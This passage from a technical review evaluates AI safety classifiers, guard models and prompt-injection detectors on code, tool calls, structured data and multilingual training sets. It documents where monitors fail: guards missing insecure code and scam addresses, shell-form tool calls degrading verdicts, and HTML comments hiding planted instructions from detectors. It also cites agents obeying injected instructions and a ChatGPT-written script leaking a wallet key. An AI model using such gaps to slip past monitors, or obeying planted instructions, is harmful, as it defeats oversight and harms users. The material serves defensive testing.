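| Classifier | Biased code with answer: recall | FPR | Insecure code, request only: recall | FPR | Insecure code with answer: recall | FPR |
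|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58 | 64 | 46 | 46 | 58 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19 | 0 | 31 | 5 | 56 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 88 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 90 | 11 | 20 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 75 | 10 | 43 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 75 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 36 | 3 |
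| Bedrock Guardrails | 20 | 0 | 31 | 28 | 71 | 60 |
| LLM Guard (with GPT-4o) | 43 | 0 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 3 |

Azure's policy may not cover insecure or biased code, so its zeros don't prove that it can't read code. Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate varied widely with the type of harm. It caught 3% of the insecure code but 71% of requests for malware in another part of the dataset, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

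Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than guessing. Given only the requests for biased code, it flagged 46% of the unsafe ones and 47% of the safe ones. On malware requests, both rates were 46%, as they were in BabelSafe, which used other prompts in other languages. In both studies, the model's verdicts seem almost unrelated to the text. The model may be that inaccurate, or both groups may have run it incorrectly.

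Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall is a quick way to check whether a classifier does better than chance. A classifier that flags at random gets zero, however often it flags. On insecure code with the answer included, Granite Guardian 5B has the largest difference of all 19 classifiers, at 33 points, but it still misses almost two-thirds of the insecure code. Bedrock has by far the highest recall of the classifiers that do better than chance, but its difference is only 11 points because it also flags 60% of the safe code.

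Bedrock has the highest F1 of the 19 classifiers, at 0.62, but a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.67, because about half the items are unsafe. On requests for biased code, ShieldGemma 2B flagged 99.6% of the unsafe requests and all of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.66. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.59 on the same requests, although it caught 42% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the safe ones. When the answers were included, ShieldGemma 2B flagged nothing. This reversal is so complete that it looks more like a fault in the set-up than the classifier's assessment of the code.

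Kang and colleagues conclude that most classifiers do better when they see the whole conversation, and attribute this to the extra context. They base this conclusion on F1, which can rise just because a classifier flags more. On insecure code, Llama Guard 3 1B's F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.52 when the answer was included, but it then flagged a larger share of the safe items than of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4's recall rose by 26 points, but its false-positive rate rose by 23. The improvement is more convincing for Granite Guardian 5B and Aegis Defensive, whose recall rose by 8 points each with almost no increase in false positives, while Granite Guardian 3B got worse.

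Several classifiers did far better on biased code than on insecure code. One possible reason is that the biased examples may contain words that give the bias away, since the instructions for writing them did not ban such words. Another is that guard policies often cover discrimination but seldom cover programming errors. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. A tester could try to separate them by replacing names such as `religion` with neutral ones such as `field_7`, giving the labellers a key to the new names, and running the classifier again.

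Some of the labels may also be wrong. As in UbuntuGuard, they come from the instructions given to the model that wrote the items, so some of the "insecure" code may have no real flaw. In the biased set, some combinations of setting and characteristic are doubtful, since a program that predicts disease may have good reason to use age. Across the whole dataset, the safe items are unsafe ones rewritten with as few changes as possible to give them a protective purpose. That works for a request with an obvious bad purpose, but a plain request for a function has no bad purpose to reverse, so it is unclear how closely the safe items match the insecure ones. Because the results pool all four programming languages, a classifier that fails only on C would be hard to spot.

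Bedrock's scores may also be out of date, because Amazon extended the service to code in November 2025, after the test. The announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), mentions harmful content in comments, names and strings, as well as attempts to inject malicious code, but gives no error rates. The content categories in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. None is specifically about security flaws, so the extension may not catch insecure code.

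### Requests for malware and requests for knowledge

An input classifier usually sees a request for code before any code exists. Many test sets for this task mix two kinds of request. "Write a keylogger" asks for a working program that records what someone types, while "explain how a keylogger works" asks for knowledge that a student or defender may also need. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) separated the two kinds in 3,133 prompts from four public benchmarks.

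Five language models from different companies labelled each prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and the majority decided. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.876 out of 1, and all five agreed on 69% of the prompts. The published bank, which is smaller than the original pool, has 1,554 code prompts and 388 knowledge prompts. The knowledge prompts all come from AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests, while the code prompts come from all four benchmarks. If a classifier does worse on one group, the cause may be how AdvBench prompts are written, so a fair comparison would use only AdvBench prompts for both groups.

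In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) built a second bank of 6,675 prompts from the original four collections and four more, and had a new panel of five models label them. Agreement was 0.767 this time, and the panel labelled 4,748 prompts as code and 1,923 as knowledge. The old and new panels chose the same label for 94% of the prompts both had judged. Qwen3-Coder-Next is listed on both panels, although the paper describes them as having no model in common. Only one vote in five was shared, so the result is still good evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on which models apply it.

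The agreement scores need care when nearly all items have the same label. In four of the eight collections, more than 99% of the prompts ask for code, and the agreement score falls to about zero even though the models gave matching labels 85% to 99% of the time. The score is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If 99% of labels are "code", two labellers who pick at random in that proportion agree 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). Real labellers who agree on 98% of items then score zero. A tester who sees a very low score on such a set should look at the raw agreement before discarding the labels.

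Mixing code and knowledge requests can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A catches 90% of code requests and 50% of knowledge requests, while B does the opposite:

| Test set | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| First bank (80% code) | 82% | 58% |
| Second bank (71% code) | 78% | 62% |
| A set with 25% code | 60% | 80% |

B looks better on the last set, although it lets through half of the requests for working malware. If the policy allows security education, many of B's extra flags are also false alarms. Requests for malware and requests for security knowledge therefore need separate scores, and someone has to decide which knowledge requests the policy forbids before counting any as misses.

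The second bank has a further complication for testing input classifiers. Its 1,995 prompts from a collection called ASTRA give a professional reason for the request, such as a security audit, which a classifier can't verify. Another 1,377 are ordinary programming requests that led models to write code containing scam addresses. Together, these two groups make up half the bank. A classifier that passes the ordinary requests is probably right, but if the tester counts every prompt as unsafe, its recall can't exceed 79%. The labels only record whether a prompt asks for code or knowledge, and neither bank includes matched safe requests for calculating a false-positive rate.

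Requests can also include existing code. Young and Moody cite results from RMCBench in which 11 language models refused 29% of malicious requests on average, but only 12% when the task was to complete or translate existing code. These results are for chat models rather than classifiers, and the tasks differ in more than form, but they are a good reason to test classifiers on unfinished programs.

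*HazardAuditor* (2026) reports a more recent result for a guard model, again on requests rather than code. The guard caught 96.5% of malicious-code requests, but only 43% of requests that would abuse computing resources and 81% of unsafe requests overall. It wrongly flagged 108 of 3,200 safe requests (3.4%). That rate covers all topics, so it doesn't show how often the guard blocks harmless programming requests. The best recall on malware requests in the policy-grounded Poly-Guard dataset was lower, at 83.5%, but the prompts differ, and the 96.5% may come from easier ones.

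### Code with a scam address in it

In November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a script written by ChatGPT that sent their wallet's private key to a scam site. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this could happen. They collected text from known scam sites and had language models turn it into ordinary programming requests, which they gave to four models. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services listed as malicious.

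The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write such code, and gave them to seven newer models. Depending on the model, between 13% and 47% of the requests produced a malicious address. They ran three guards on the requests and on the malicious programs:

| Guard | Requests flagged | Malicious programs flagged | Flagged when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0 of 1,377 | 8 of 3,441 (0.2%) | – |
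| OpenAI's moderation service | 9 of 1,377 | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 (0.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88 of 1,377 | 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |

Nvidia's Nemotron guard missed nearly every program even though Chen and colleagues had added "use of scam API/website" to its policy. It assigned all eight programs it caught to another category, criminal planning. So a fair test must state the policy first, but doing so doesn't give a guard the information needed to apply it.

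The program's text doesn't show who controls the address. A harmless version could differ only in using a legitimate payment company's address instead of the scam address. A guard that reads only the text has to recognise the address from its training or guess from its spelling. Llama Guard's higher figures may not mean it recognised the addresses, because some of the requests involve things like mixing Bitcoin without keeping logs, which could look suspicious whatever the address. The figures cover only malicious programs, so they don't show how often Llama Guard would flag the same program with a harmless address.

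Chen and colleagues recommend extracting the addresses from generated code and checking them against lists of known scams. They also gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check its addresses, which reduced its rate of malicious code from 50% to 29%. A lookup would do much better on this benchmark, but partly because the same kind of lookup produced the labels. If a tester uses one service both to label the addresses and to check them, recall is 100% by definition. A realistic test would need addresses that turned out to be scams only after the lookup had run. The researchers found 62 scam domains that were missing from a major list until they reported them.

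### A checklist for a code test

None of these studies gives a classifier the same harmful content once as prose and once as code, so they don't measure how much the change of form costs on its own. A tester who wants to know that, and to avoid the other problems above, can build the test as follows:

1. Write down the policy before collecting any items, and decide which of the four kinds of harmful code it covers. Give the policy to the classifier if it can read one. Items outside the policy don't count as misses.
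2. Match each harmful program with a harmless one that differs as little as possible. Security patches are a good source, because they provide the same code with and without the flaw. For malware, use administration tools that run similar commands. A programmer should check both versions, and run them in isolation where the label depends on what they do.
3. Write the same programs in several programming languages, including any that are common on the service. Treat all versions of one program as a single cluster when calculating error bars.
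4. Test some programs again with the comments removed and the variables renamed. If many verdicts change, the classifier was relying on the words. It is also worth adding and removing the markers that set off a code block, since a classifier can pick up habits about these from its training data.
5. Test requests, finished code and unfinished code separately. Shell or Python commands that an agent is about to run need their own test, because their label also depends on what the user asked for.
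6. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each kind of harm and each programming language, with the number of safe and unsafe items behind them.

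## Testing tool calls, JSON and tables

A tool call, the message that instructs other software to do something such as add an event to a calendar, names a tool and gives the values the tool needs, called arguments. Many agents write their calls in JSON, but agents that work by writing code put the same action inside a program or a shell command, the kind of line a person types at a computer's command prompt:

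| Form | The same action |
|---|---|
| JSON | `create_event` with `{"title": "Dentist", "date": "2026-12-14"}` |
| Python | `execute_python` with `create_event(title='Dentist', date='2026-12-14')` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` with `create_event --title Dentist --date 2026-12-14` |
| Sentence | I will now add an event called Dentist on 2026-12-14. |

All four add the same event, so a guard should give all four the same verdict.

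Ordinary guard models are poor at judging tool calls, even in JSON. *ToolSafe* reports results on 1,220 agent steps from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of the unsafe steps and Llama Guard 3 caught 22%. An unsafe step may contain no harmful words, as when an agent makes a bank transfer on an attacker's orders. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step, but its 56% accuracy means it also blocked about 62% of the safe ones. Because of these weaknesses, several groups have built guards specifically for agents.

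### How ToolRosetta keeps the labels

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built ToolRosetta to measure how changing only the form of a tool call affects a guard's verdict. They used the same 1,220 AgentDojo steps, plus 718 from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which most of the harm comes from the user's request.

A program writes Python and shell versions of each call, then parses each version to recover the tool and its arguments. A step stays in the test only if these match the original exactly, and none of the 6,764 converted steps (including some from a third benchmark) failed this check. The user's request and the history don't change either, so the original label still applies.

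A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had to write the sentences. It included every argument value word for word and left out the tool name. A second model recovered the exact call from about 91% of the sentences, and nearly all the others passed a review by Claude. The sentences' labels are therefore a little less certain than those of the code versions.

The test has two placebos. One adds a trailing space to the call. The other leaves the call in JSON but adds a Python tool to the agent's list of tools, because a guard might be more likely to flag an agent that can run code, regardless of what the agent does with it. The second placebo raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points.

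The eleven guards in the results are five specialised agent guards, five general-purpose models with a safety prompt, and a second copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash that isn't given the user's request.

### Stable frontier models, unstable specialised guards

Rewriting the tool calls as Python or shell commands changed the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, by at most 3.4 percentage points. The largest change was in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm with shell commands, where it blocked a net seven more of the 206 safe steps. Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose by 2.5 points.

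None of Gemini's verdicts on AgentDojo changed in either code form. But none changed when the user's request was removed either, and the planted instruction that makes a step unsafe is in the history, which ToolRosetta doesn't alter. AgentHarm is a harder test of whether a guard can read the call, because the call itself is often harmful. Gemini's flip rate there was only 0.3 points above the placebo, so its stability doesn't depend entirely on the history.

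Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more safe steps in shell form. These are the results on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points:

| Guard | False-positive rate, JSON | Change in Python | Change in shell | Recall, JSON | Change in shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5 | +47 | 31% | +35 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +19 | +30 | 100% | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13 | +27 | 91% | +6 |
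| TS-Guard | 8% | +5 | +21 | 88% | +7 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +1 | 0 | 99% | 0 |

In shell form, Safiron flags about 66% of unsafe steps and 63% of safe ones, which is hardly better than guessing. AgentDoG blocks more than 90% of safe steps. However, Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were designed to judge whole plans or completed runs, and all three were already weak on single steps in JSON. The results show that the form of the call affects them, but are little evidence of how well they do their intended job.

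TS-Guard is a better test case because it was designed to judge single steps. For each step, it writes a short analysis and answers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to someone else's attack, and how safe the call is. *ToolSafe* describes training it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 steps, with each right answer earning a third of the reward. The calls in the training data had JSON arguments.

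When the steps were written in shell form, TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose from 7.8% to 29%, and it blocked 196 of the 868 safe steps it had previously let through. If the guard's errors are independent, this increase would raise the chance of at least one blocked call in a task with five safe calls from 33% to 82%.

TS-Guard's recall rose too, by 6.6 points, but its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe steps that the guard passes, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard had become worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones, not just more cautious. An operator could have undone mere added caution by raising the threshold.

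A fall in balanced accuracy doesn't quite prove that the guard is worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones, because setting the threshold much too low can cause the same fall. A rough calculation can separate the two explanations if we assume that the guard's underlying scores for safe and unsafe steps follow bell curves of the same width. Raising the threshold for shell commands until the false-positive rate was back to 7.8% would then give a recall of about 78%, ten points lower than in JSON. Under that assumption, a lower effective threshold explains part of the change, but the guard is also worse at telling the steps apart, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

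Changing the format can also change which of two guards performs better. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard ranked fifth of eight guards when the calls were in JSON and last when they were in shell form. It did worse in shell form even on familiar content. Most of its training steps came from a benchmark called ASB, and its false-positive rate on other parts of ASB rose by 38 points in shell form.

It isn't clear what about the shell form causes this. An unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation, because plain sentences also look very different from JSON but left TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo unchanged. The guard may associate the name `execute_bash` with danger. The second placebo can't rule this out, since it adds a Python tool, not a shell one. A tester could check by adding `execute_bash` to the tool list and leaving the calls in JSON.

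### Why StepGuard may have held steady

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its guard on groups of four agent runs. One run contains an unsafe action at a chosen step. Two others are identical up to that step, but then the agent refuses the risky action in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. The fourth uses the same tools for an ordinary task. Since the same tools and much of the same history appear under both the safe and unsafe labels, the guard can't learn to block a call just because of the tool it uses.

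They then trained it further with a method that gives more weight to whichever kind of action the guard currently judges less accurately. For example, if it correctly judges 95% of unsafe actions and 80% of safe ones, the safe ones count for more in the next update. The gap between the two accuracies was 8 points with this method, compared with 13 with ordinary reinforcement learning. In live tests, StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks by 77% on average, while the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points.

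Either part of this training could explain why StepGuard's error rates barely moved, but five guards are too few to tell. AgentDoG helps rule out model size and input format as explanations. It also has 4 billion parameters and also received each call as a record with the tool and arguments already separated, but its false-positive rate rose by 30 points. Testing the role of the matched runs would require training the same base model with and without them, then running both versions on ToolRosetta.

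On the AgentDojo steps in JSON, StepGuard was more accurate than TS-Guard (95.7% compared with 91.7%), but on AgentHarm it was less accurate (73.8% compared with 76.2%). It also can't process calls written as sentences, because its input format requires a tool and arguments.

### What the guard reads besides the call

Before each call, the agents in these benchmarks write a short thought explaining what they are about to do. ToolRosetta includes a version without the thought, and most guards that normally see it changed some verdicts when it was removed. On AgentDojo, removing it led AgentDoG to block 12 percentage points more of the safe steps and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 5 points more. Claude blocked 3 points fewer of the safe steps and caught about as many unsafe ones. It may have blocked fewer safe steps because the thought often repeats the attacker's planted instruction, which could make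 a safe step look suspicious.

Removing the agent's thoughts lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when the user's request was also hidden, but didn't lower it when the request was included. Gemini seems to infer the purpose of a tool call from the request if it has one, and from the agent's thoughts if it doesn't. This test covered only Gemini, so the explanation may not hold for the specialised guards.

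An operator whose agent hides its reasoning, or writes none, should therefore test the guard on inputs without reasoning. A benchmark that includes reasoning could give inaccurate estimates of both error rates.

### Turning the command back into a call

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also put a parser of about forty lines in front of the guard. It recovers the tool and arguments from the Python or shell string and gives the guard the original JSON call. This necessarily removes the whole effect, because a program wrote each command by a fixed rule and the parser reverses that rule, so the guard receives exactly the same text as in the first test.

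The code that agents write for real work is seldom so simple. A script may read a list of customers from a file, select some of them and email each one. No single JSON call is equivalent to this script, and its recipients depend on the file's contents when it runs. Other commands download a second program and run it, so the text given to the guard doesn't contain the action. ToolRosetta also uses only one style for each form, while people and models write the same shell command in many ways.

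A parser is still useful for agents whose commands mostly correspond to known tools. The operator can convert the commands that match a known pattern into JSON calls and count the rest. The unmatched commands need their own test set because the guard will receive them as raw code, and its error rates on JSON calls don't predict its error rates on code.

### TraceSafe and skill with structured data

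*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards judge agent runs with several tool calls. A program took runs in which an agent had completed its task correctly, made one change to each, and cut off everything after the changed step. There are 12 kinds of change, with 90 runs for each. Some are attacks, such as a planted instruction, and some are leaks, such as passing a password-like key to a weather tool. Others are errors, such as an invented file name or a tool description that contradicts the tool's name.

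The program's edit determines the label, so nobody has to judge each run, but some labels are doubtful. In one published example, the edit marks a tool's optional setting as outdated, but the agent's call doesn't use that setting. GPT-5 mini classified the run as safe. The study presents this as a failure, although the call seems harmless.

The specialised guards missed most of the changes. When given no definitions of the risks, Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of a user's personal details but only 2% to 3% of the planted instructions. Many general-purpose models flagged too many unchanged runs. GPT-5 mini, for instance, flagged 83% of them.

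The wording of the question made a large difference. When Qwen3-14B was given definitions of the risks and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it flagged 90% of the unchanged runs. When it had to choose between "benign" and four groups of risks, it flagged only 16% of the unchanged runs and still detected 83% of the unsafe ones. A tester who compares formats therefore has to keep the question the same, or the effect of the wording could hide the effect of the format.

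The researchers then checked how the guards' scores correlated with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 with a test that involves spotting false statements in text based on structured data, and 0.63 with a coding test. It was only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that guards' performance on tool calls is limited mainly by how well they read structured data.

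With 20 guards, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.53 to 0.91, so the association is probably real. The interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from −0.40 to 0.48, so a moderate link with jailbreak resistance is still possible. Both intervals are too narrow if some guards lack a score on the other benchmark, or if related models behave alike, as the several Qwen models in the study may.

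The correlation also doesn't show that better reading of JSON makes a guard safer, because newer or more capable models may do better on both tests. If the specialised guards score low on both, they could produce the correlation even with no link among the general-purpose models. StrongREJECT measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different task from noticing harm in someone else's actions. A more direct test would be to train one guard further on reading structured data, with no safety examples, and check whether it catches more unsafe calls.

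TS-Guard classifies AgentDojo calls well in JSON but much worse in shell form, which suggests that testers can't treat a good JSON score as evidence of performance in other formats.

### Markup and the text that tools return

Agents also receive structured text. A calendar tool may return events in YAML, which puts a key such as `title:` before each value, and a web page arrives with HTML tags. Many services check this text for planted instructions before the agent reads it, using a small classifier called a prompt-injection detector.

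In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of these detectors on text that was certain to be safe. A program ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacks and no language model, and recorded what the tools returned. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30% of AgentDojo's YAML outputs and 67% of τ-bench's JSON outputs. A detector's false-alarm rate on prose is therefore a poor guide to its rate on structured text. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the tool output "Password updated." its highest possible score.

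Removing the structure shows how much of this comes from the format:

| Detector and text | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, software README files without their markup | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, the same files | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo outputs without the YAML keys | 20.0% | 6.7% |

Removing the keys reduced PIGuard's false alarms at the default threshold and left its recall on the AgentDojo outputs at about 73% to 74%. But it didn't make PIGuard a good detector of these attacks. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of safe outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught just 3% of the attacks even without the keys. Removing markup can also hide attacks from the detector. If an attacker puts an instruction in an HTML comment, it will be removed from the detector's input but will still reach an agent that receives the original page.

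A label saying where a text came from can matter even more than the markup. On τ-bench, the detector Sheltron, which accepts such a label, flagged 86% of safe outputs when the label was "other" and 4% when it was "tool result", so a test has to use the same label as the live service.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares texts with and without a tool-call wrapper. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) With the wrapper, the system flagged 3% of safe texts, down from 21%, and 98% of malicious texts, up from 86%.

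This improvement in both error rates is suspicious, because a wrapper unrelated to the content shouldn't make the verdicts so much more accurate. The paper refers to a specific "benign wrapper" of 96 characters. If the safe and malicious texts had different wrappers, the system could have reached the right verdict from the wrapper alone. One component received almost nothing but the wrapper, and this accounts for 22 of the 139 false alarms that disappeared. A paired test should put safe and unsafe texts in identical wrappers.

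### Tables, spreadsheets and XML

Few studies measure how well safety classifiers catch harmful content in tables, spreadsheets or XML, which encloses each value in named tags. The closest benchmark is BIPIA, which has instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Liu reports BIPIA results by type of attack, but not separately for tables. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo, but PIGuard's training data included over a thousand complete BIPIA inputs.

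The paired method could fill this gap. Starting from records with separate fields is easiest, because a program can turn a record into any format but can't reliably extract fields from free text. An unsafe record might list the ingredients, amounts and steps for making a poisonous gas, and its safe counterpart could have the same fields for a household cleaner. The program writes each record as sentences, a table, XML and HTML, then reads each version back to check that no value has changed.

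It is useful to test a harmful paragraph both in a single table cell and split across many cells. If the classifier misses the single-cell version, the markup is the likely cause. If it misses only the split version, it probably can't combine the pieces. As a control, testers can leave the paragraph as prose and add a small, harmless table after it to see whether a table's presence alone changes the verdict.

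Length needs a separate check. XML puts tags around every value, so a long record may exceed the classifier's input limit in XML but not as prose. Some services cut long texts into pieces and classify each one. A row that contains only "250, 40, 3" can't be interpreted if the column headings are in another piece, so the test should include harmful rows near the end of long tables.

For spreadsheets, the test should start with the original file. A converter usually turns the file into text for the classifier, and may leave out comments, formulas or hidden sheets. If the main model gets the full file, the classifier can miss harmful content that it would have recognised had the converter kept it.

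## Building training data in many languages and formats

Developers who find a gap in a classifier's coverage usually try to close it with more training data. Most labelled data is in English, so they usually translate a labelled English collection, remove the bad rows, balance the safe and unsafe examples, and train on the result. Any of these steps can cause the classifier to learn something false, and the mistake may only show in a language that nobody on the team reads.

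### PolyGuard: one English collection in 17 languages

PolyGuard's training data, PolyGuardMix, has about 1.91 million rows. Roughly 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix, an English collection of requests and answers with safety labels, and from machine translations of it. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots in many languages.

Kumar and colleagues first added harm categories to the English rows. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each proposed categories, and a larger model settled disagreements, mostly in favour of reporting a violation. Each translation was then given the same labels as its English original. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performs poorly in languages other than English.

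They needed two translation models, TowerInstruct and NLLB, because neither was good at every language. TowerInstruct doesn't support Hindi, and GPT-4o rated 1,691 of its 1,725 Hindi translations of prompts as bad, compared with 69 for NLLB. Long answers had errors even in well-supported languages. GPT-4o found only about a third of TowerInstruct's Spanish translations of answers entirely correct, though it rated just 5% as bad.

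To see whether such errors changed the labels, speakers of the 16 other languages checked 50 texts in each, with three people per text. They often disagreed about what was harmful, with agreement on the English originals between 0.34 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect. But the majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always matched, with agreement averaging 0.94 and lowest in Japanese, at 0.76. The same people judged both versions and probably tended to repeat their first label, which makes this result somewhat less reassuring.

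GPT-4o created the matching test set, PolyGuardPrompts, by translating WildGuardMix's 1,725 test items, then criticising and revising its own translations. The set's roughly 29,000 rows are 17 versions of the same items, so each item counts as one cluster when a tester pools languages. PolyGuard-Qwen scored an F1 of 87.1 on the requests, while Llama Guard 3, the best of the other guards in the comparison, scored 68.0. Part of that lead probably exists because WildGuardMix also supplied most of PolyGuard's training data.

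None of the 17 languages is low-resource. Kumar and colleagues could not find translation models good enough to extend the method to such languages.

### What real conversations add

Kumar and colleagues also trained three base models on the translated data alone, on the real conversations alone and on both. Each cell gives the three scores in that order:

| Base model | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four multilingual benchmarks (F1) | Eight sets of unsafe text (recall) |
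|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 / 64.7 / 83.8 | 74.6 / 74.6 / 74.9 | 79.8 / 82.3 / 81.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 84.3 / 63.1 / 83.4 | 73.9 / 75.4 / 73.9 | 77.1 / 85.8 / 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 82.2 / 59.4 / 80.1 | 70.0 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 74.8 / 72.2 / 78.8 |

Combining translated data with real conversations reportedly makes the models more robust, but the effect is small and mixed. Adding real conversations to the translations lowered scores on PolyGuardPrompts by 1 to 2 points and changed scores on the four multilingual benchmarks by less than half a point. Recall rose by 0.2 to 4 points on the test sets that contain only unsafe text, but a model that simply flags more text would also improve on those. Each result comes from a single run.

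Surprisingly, for the two larger models, about 430,000 real conversations alone worked at least as well on the outside tests as 1.47 million translated rows. The real conversations did much worse on PolyGuardPrompts, perhaps because they contain different harms. Their most common categories are sexual content and sex crimes, while non-violent crime and hate are the most common in WildGuardMix.

Removing poor translations didn't reliably help either. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to recognise them and dropped the rows it rejected. Ministral then did better on most tests, but Qwen did worse. They guess that some messy training data is useful because the tests contain messy text too.

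### Adapting the content before translating it

Translation alone leaves a Hindi speaker asking for a fake American Social Security card. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to fix this for Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 samples in nine languages. They started from about 30,000 labelled English training rows and processed them in five steps:

1. **Sort.** A language model separated rows tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of the total, from generic ones.
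2. **Adapt.** Another model rewrote the culture-specific rows for each target region, still in English. For India, the Social Security card became an Aadhaar card.
3. **Relabel.** Four models voted on whether each adapted row was safe. The row stayed only if the majority agreed with the original label.
4. **Translate.** Google Translate produced the other eight languages. Unlike many language models, it doesn't refuse harmful text.
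5. **Filter.** The researchers translated each row back into English and had a guard model label both English versions. They dropped the row if the labels differed, or if another model rated the translation below 3.5 out of 5.

They also generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts with answers in English and translated those.

The vote in step 3 removes adaptations that accidentally change the harm, but it also removes text that is harmless in one culture and offensive in another, which is where a classifier most needs local data. The loss appears to have been substantial. The 7,400 culture-specific training rows would make 66,600 rows in nine languages, but the published count is only 48,300, while the generic rows lost less than 1%.

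Back-translation can also miss slang that was translated literally. If Google Translate renders "snow", meaning cocaine, literally in Hindi, translating it back gives "snow" again, so both English versions get the label "unsafe" and the mistranslated row stays in the dataset.

Joshi and colleagues trained the same base model on successive versions of the data. The table gives F1, averaged over nine languages:

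| Training data | Average of eight scores | Culture-specific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 81.7 | 93.0 |
| Adapted, then translated | 82.8 | 94.8 |
| With jailbreaks added | 83.1 | 95.0 |
| With quality filtering added | 84.2 | 95.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, for comparison | 83.1 | 95.1 |

Adaptation raised the average by about one point. About three-quarters of that gain came from PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, which don't specifically test culture. On the culture-specific prompts, PolyGuard-Qwen, without any adaptation, did as well as the final model. But it was one of the four voters in step 3, so the vote may have favoured prompts that it labels correctly.

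The vote also seems to have made the test easier outside English. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 88.8 on the culture-specific prompts in English, which needed no adaptation, and averaged 95.9 in the other eight languages. It is more likely that the vote removed many of the ambiguous prompts than that the classifier works better in languages such as Thai than in English. The vote may also have changed the share of unsafe prompts.

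Quality filtering raised the average by another point, whereas Kumar and colleagues' filter did not. Checking whether the label is still correct after translation may be more useful than checking the translation's quality, but Joshi and colleagues applied both checks at once, so the results don't show which helped more.

They also varied the number of training languages and tested on 17. Going from two languages to four raised F1 by 4 to 8 points, but going from four to twelve added at most one more point. Plenty of text is available in all 17, so the result may not hold for low-resource languages such as Amharic or Igbo.

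Developers who reuse a published dataset also inherit its flaws. *IndicGuard* takes the culture-specific rows that Nvidia's pipeline produced for Hindi and machine-translates them into nine more languages. The Tamil and Urdu versions of these rows therefore describe settings that a model chose for India as a whole.

### Every language needs safe and unsafe examples

In *HaloGuard 1.0*, its report on its own product, Astroware AI is unusually open about what went wrong while it built the training data. The faults are probably more reliable evidence than the scores, since a company has little reason to invent faults.

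HaloGuard 1.0 is an input classifier. Its data consists of 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages, most of them written by language models from a detailed safety policy. For each kind of harm, the models also wrote harmless prompts on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. For example, a request about using accelerants to commit arson has a counterpart about how investigators detect accelerants. These pairs stop the classifier from treating a word like "accelerant" as proof of harm.

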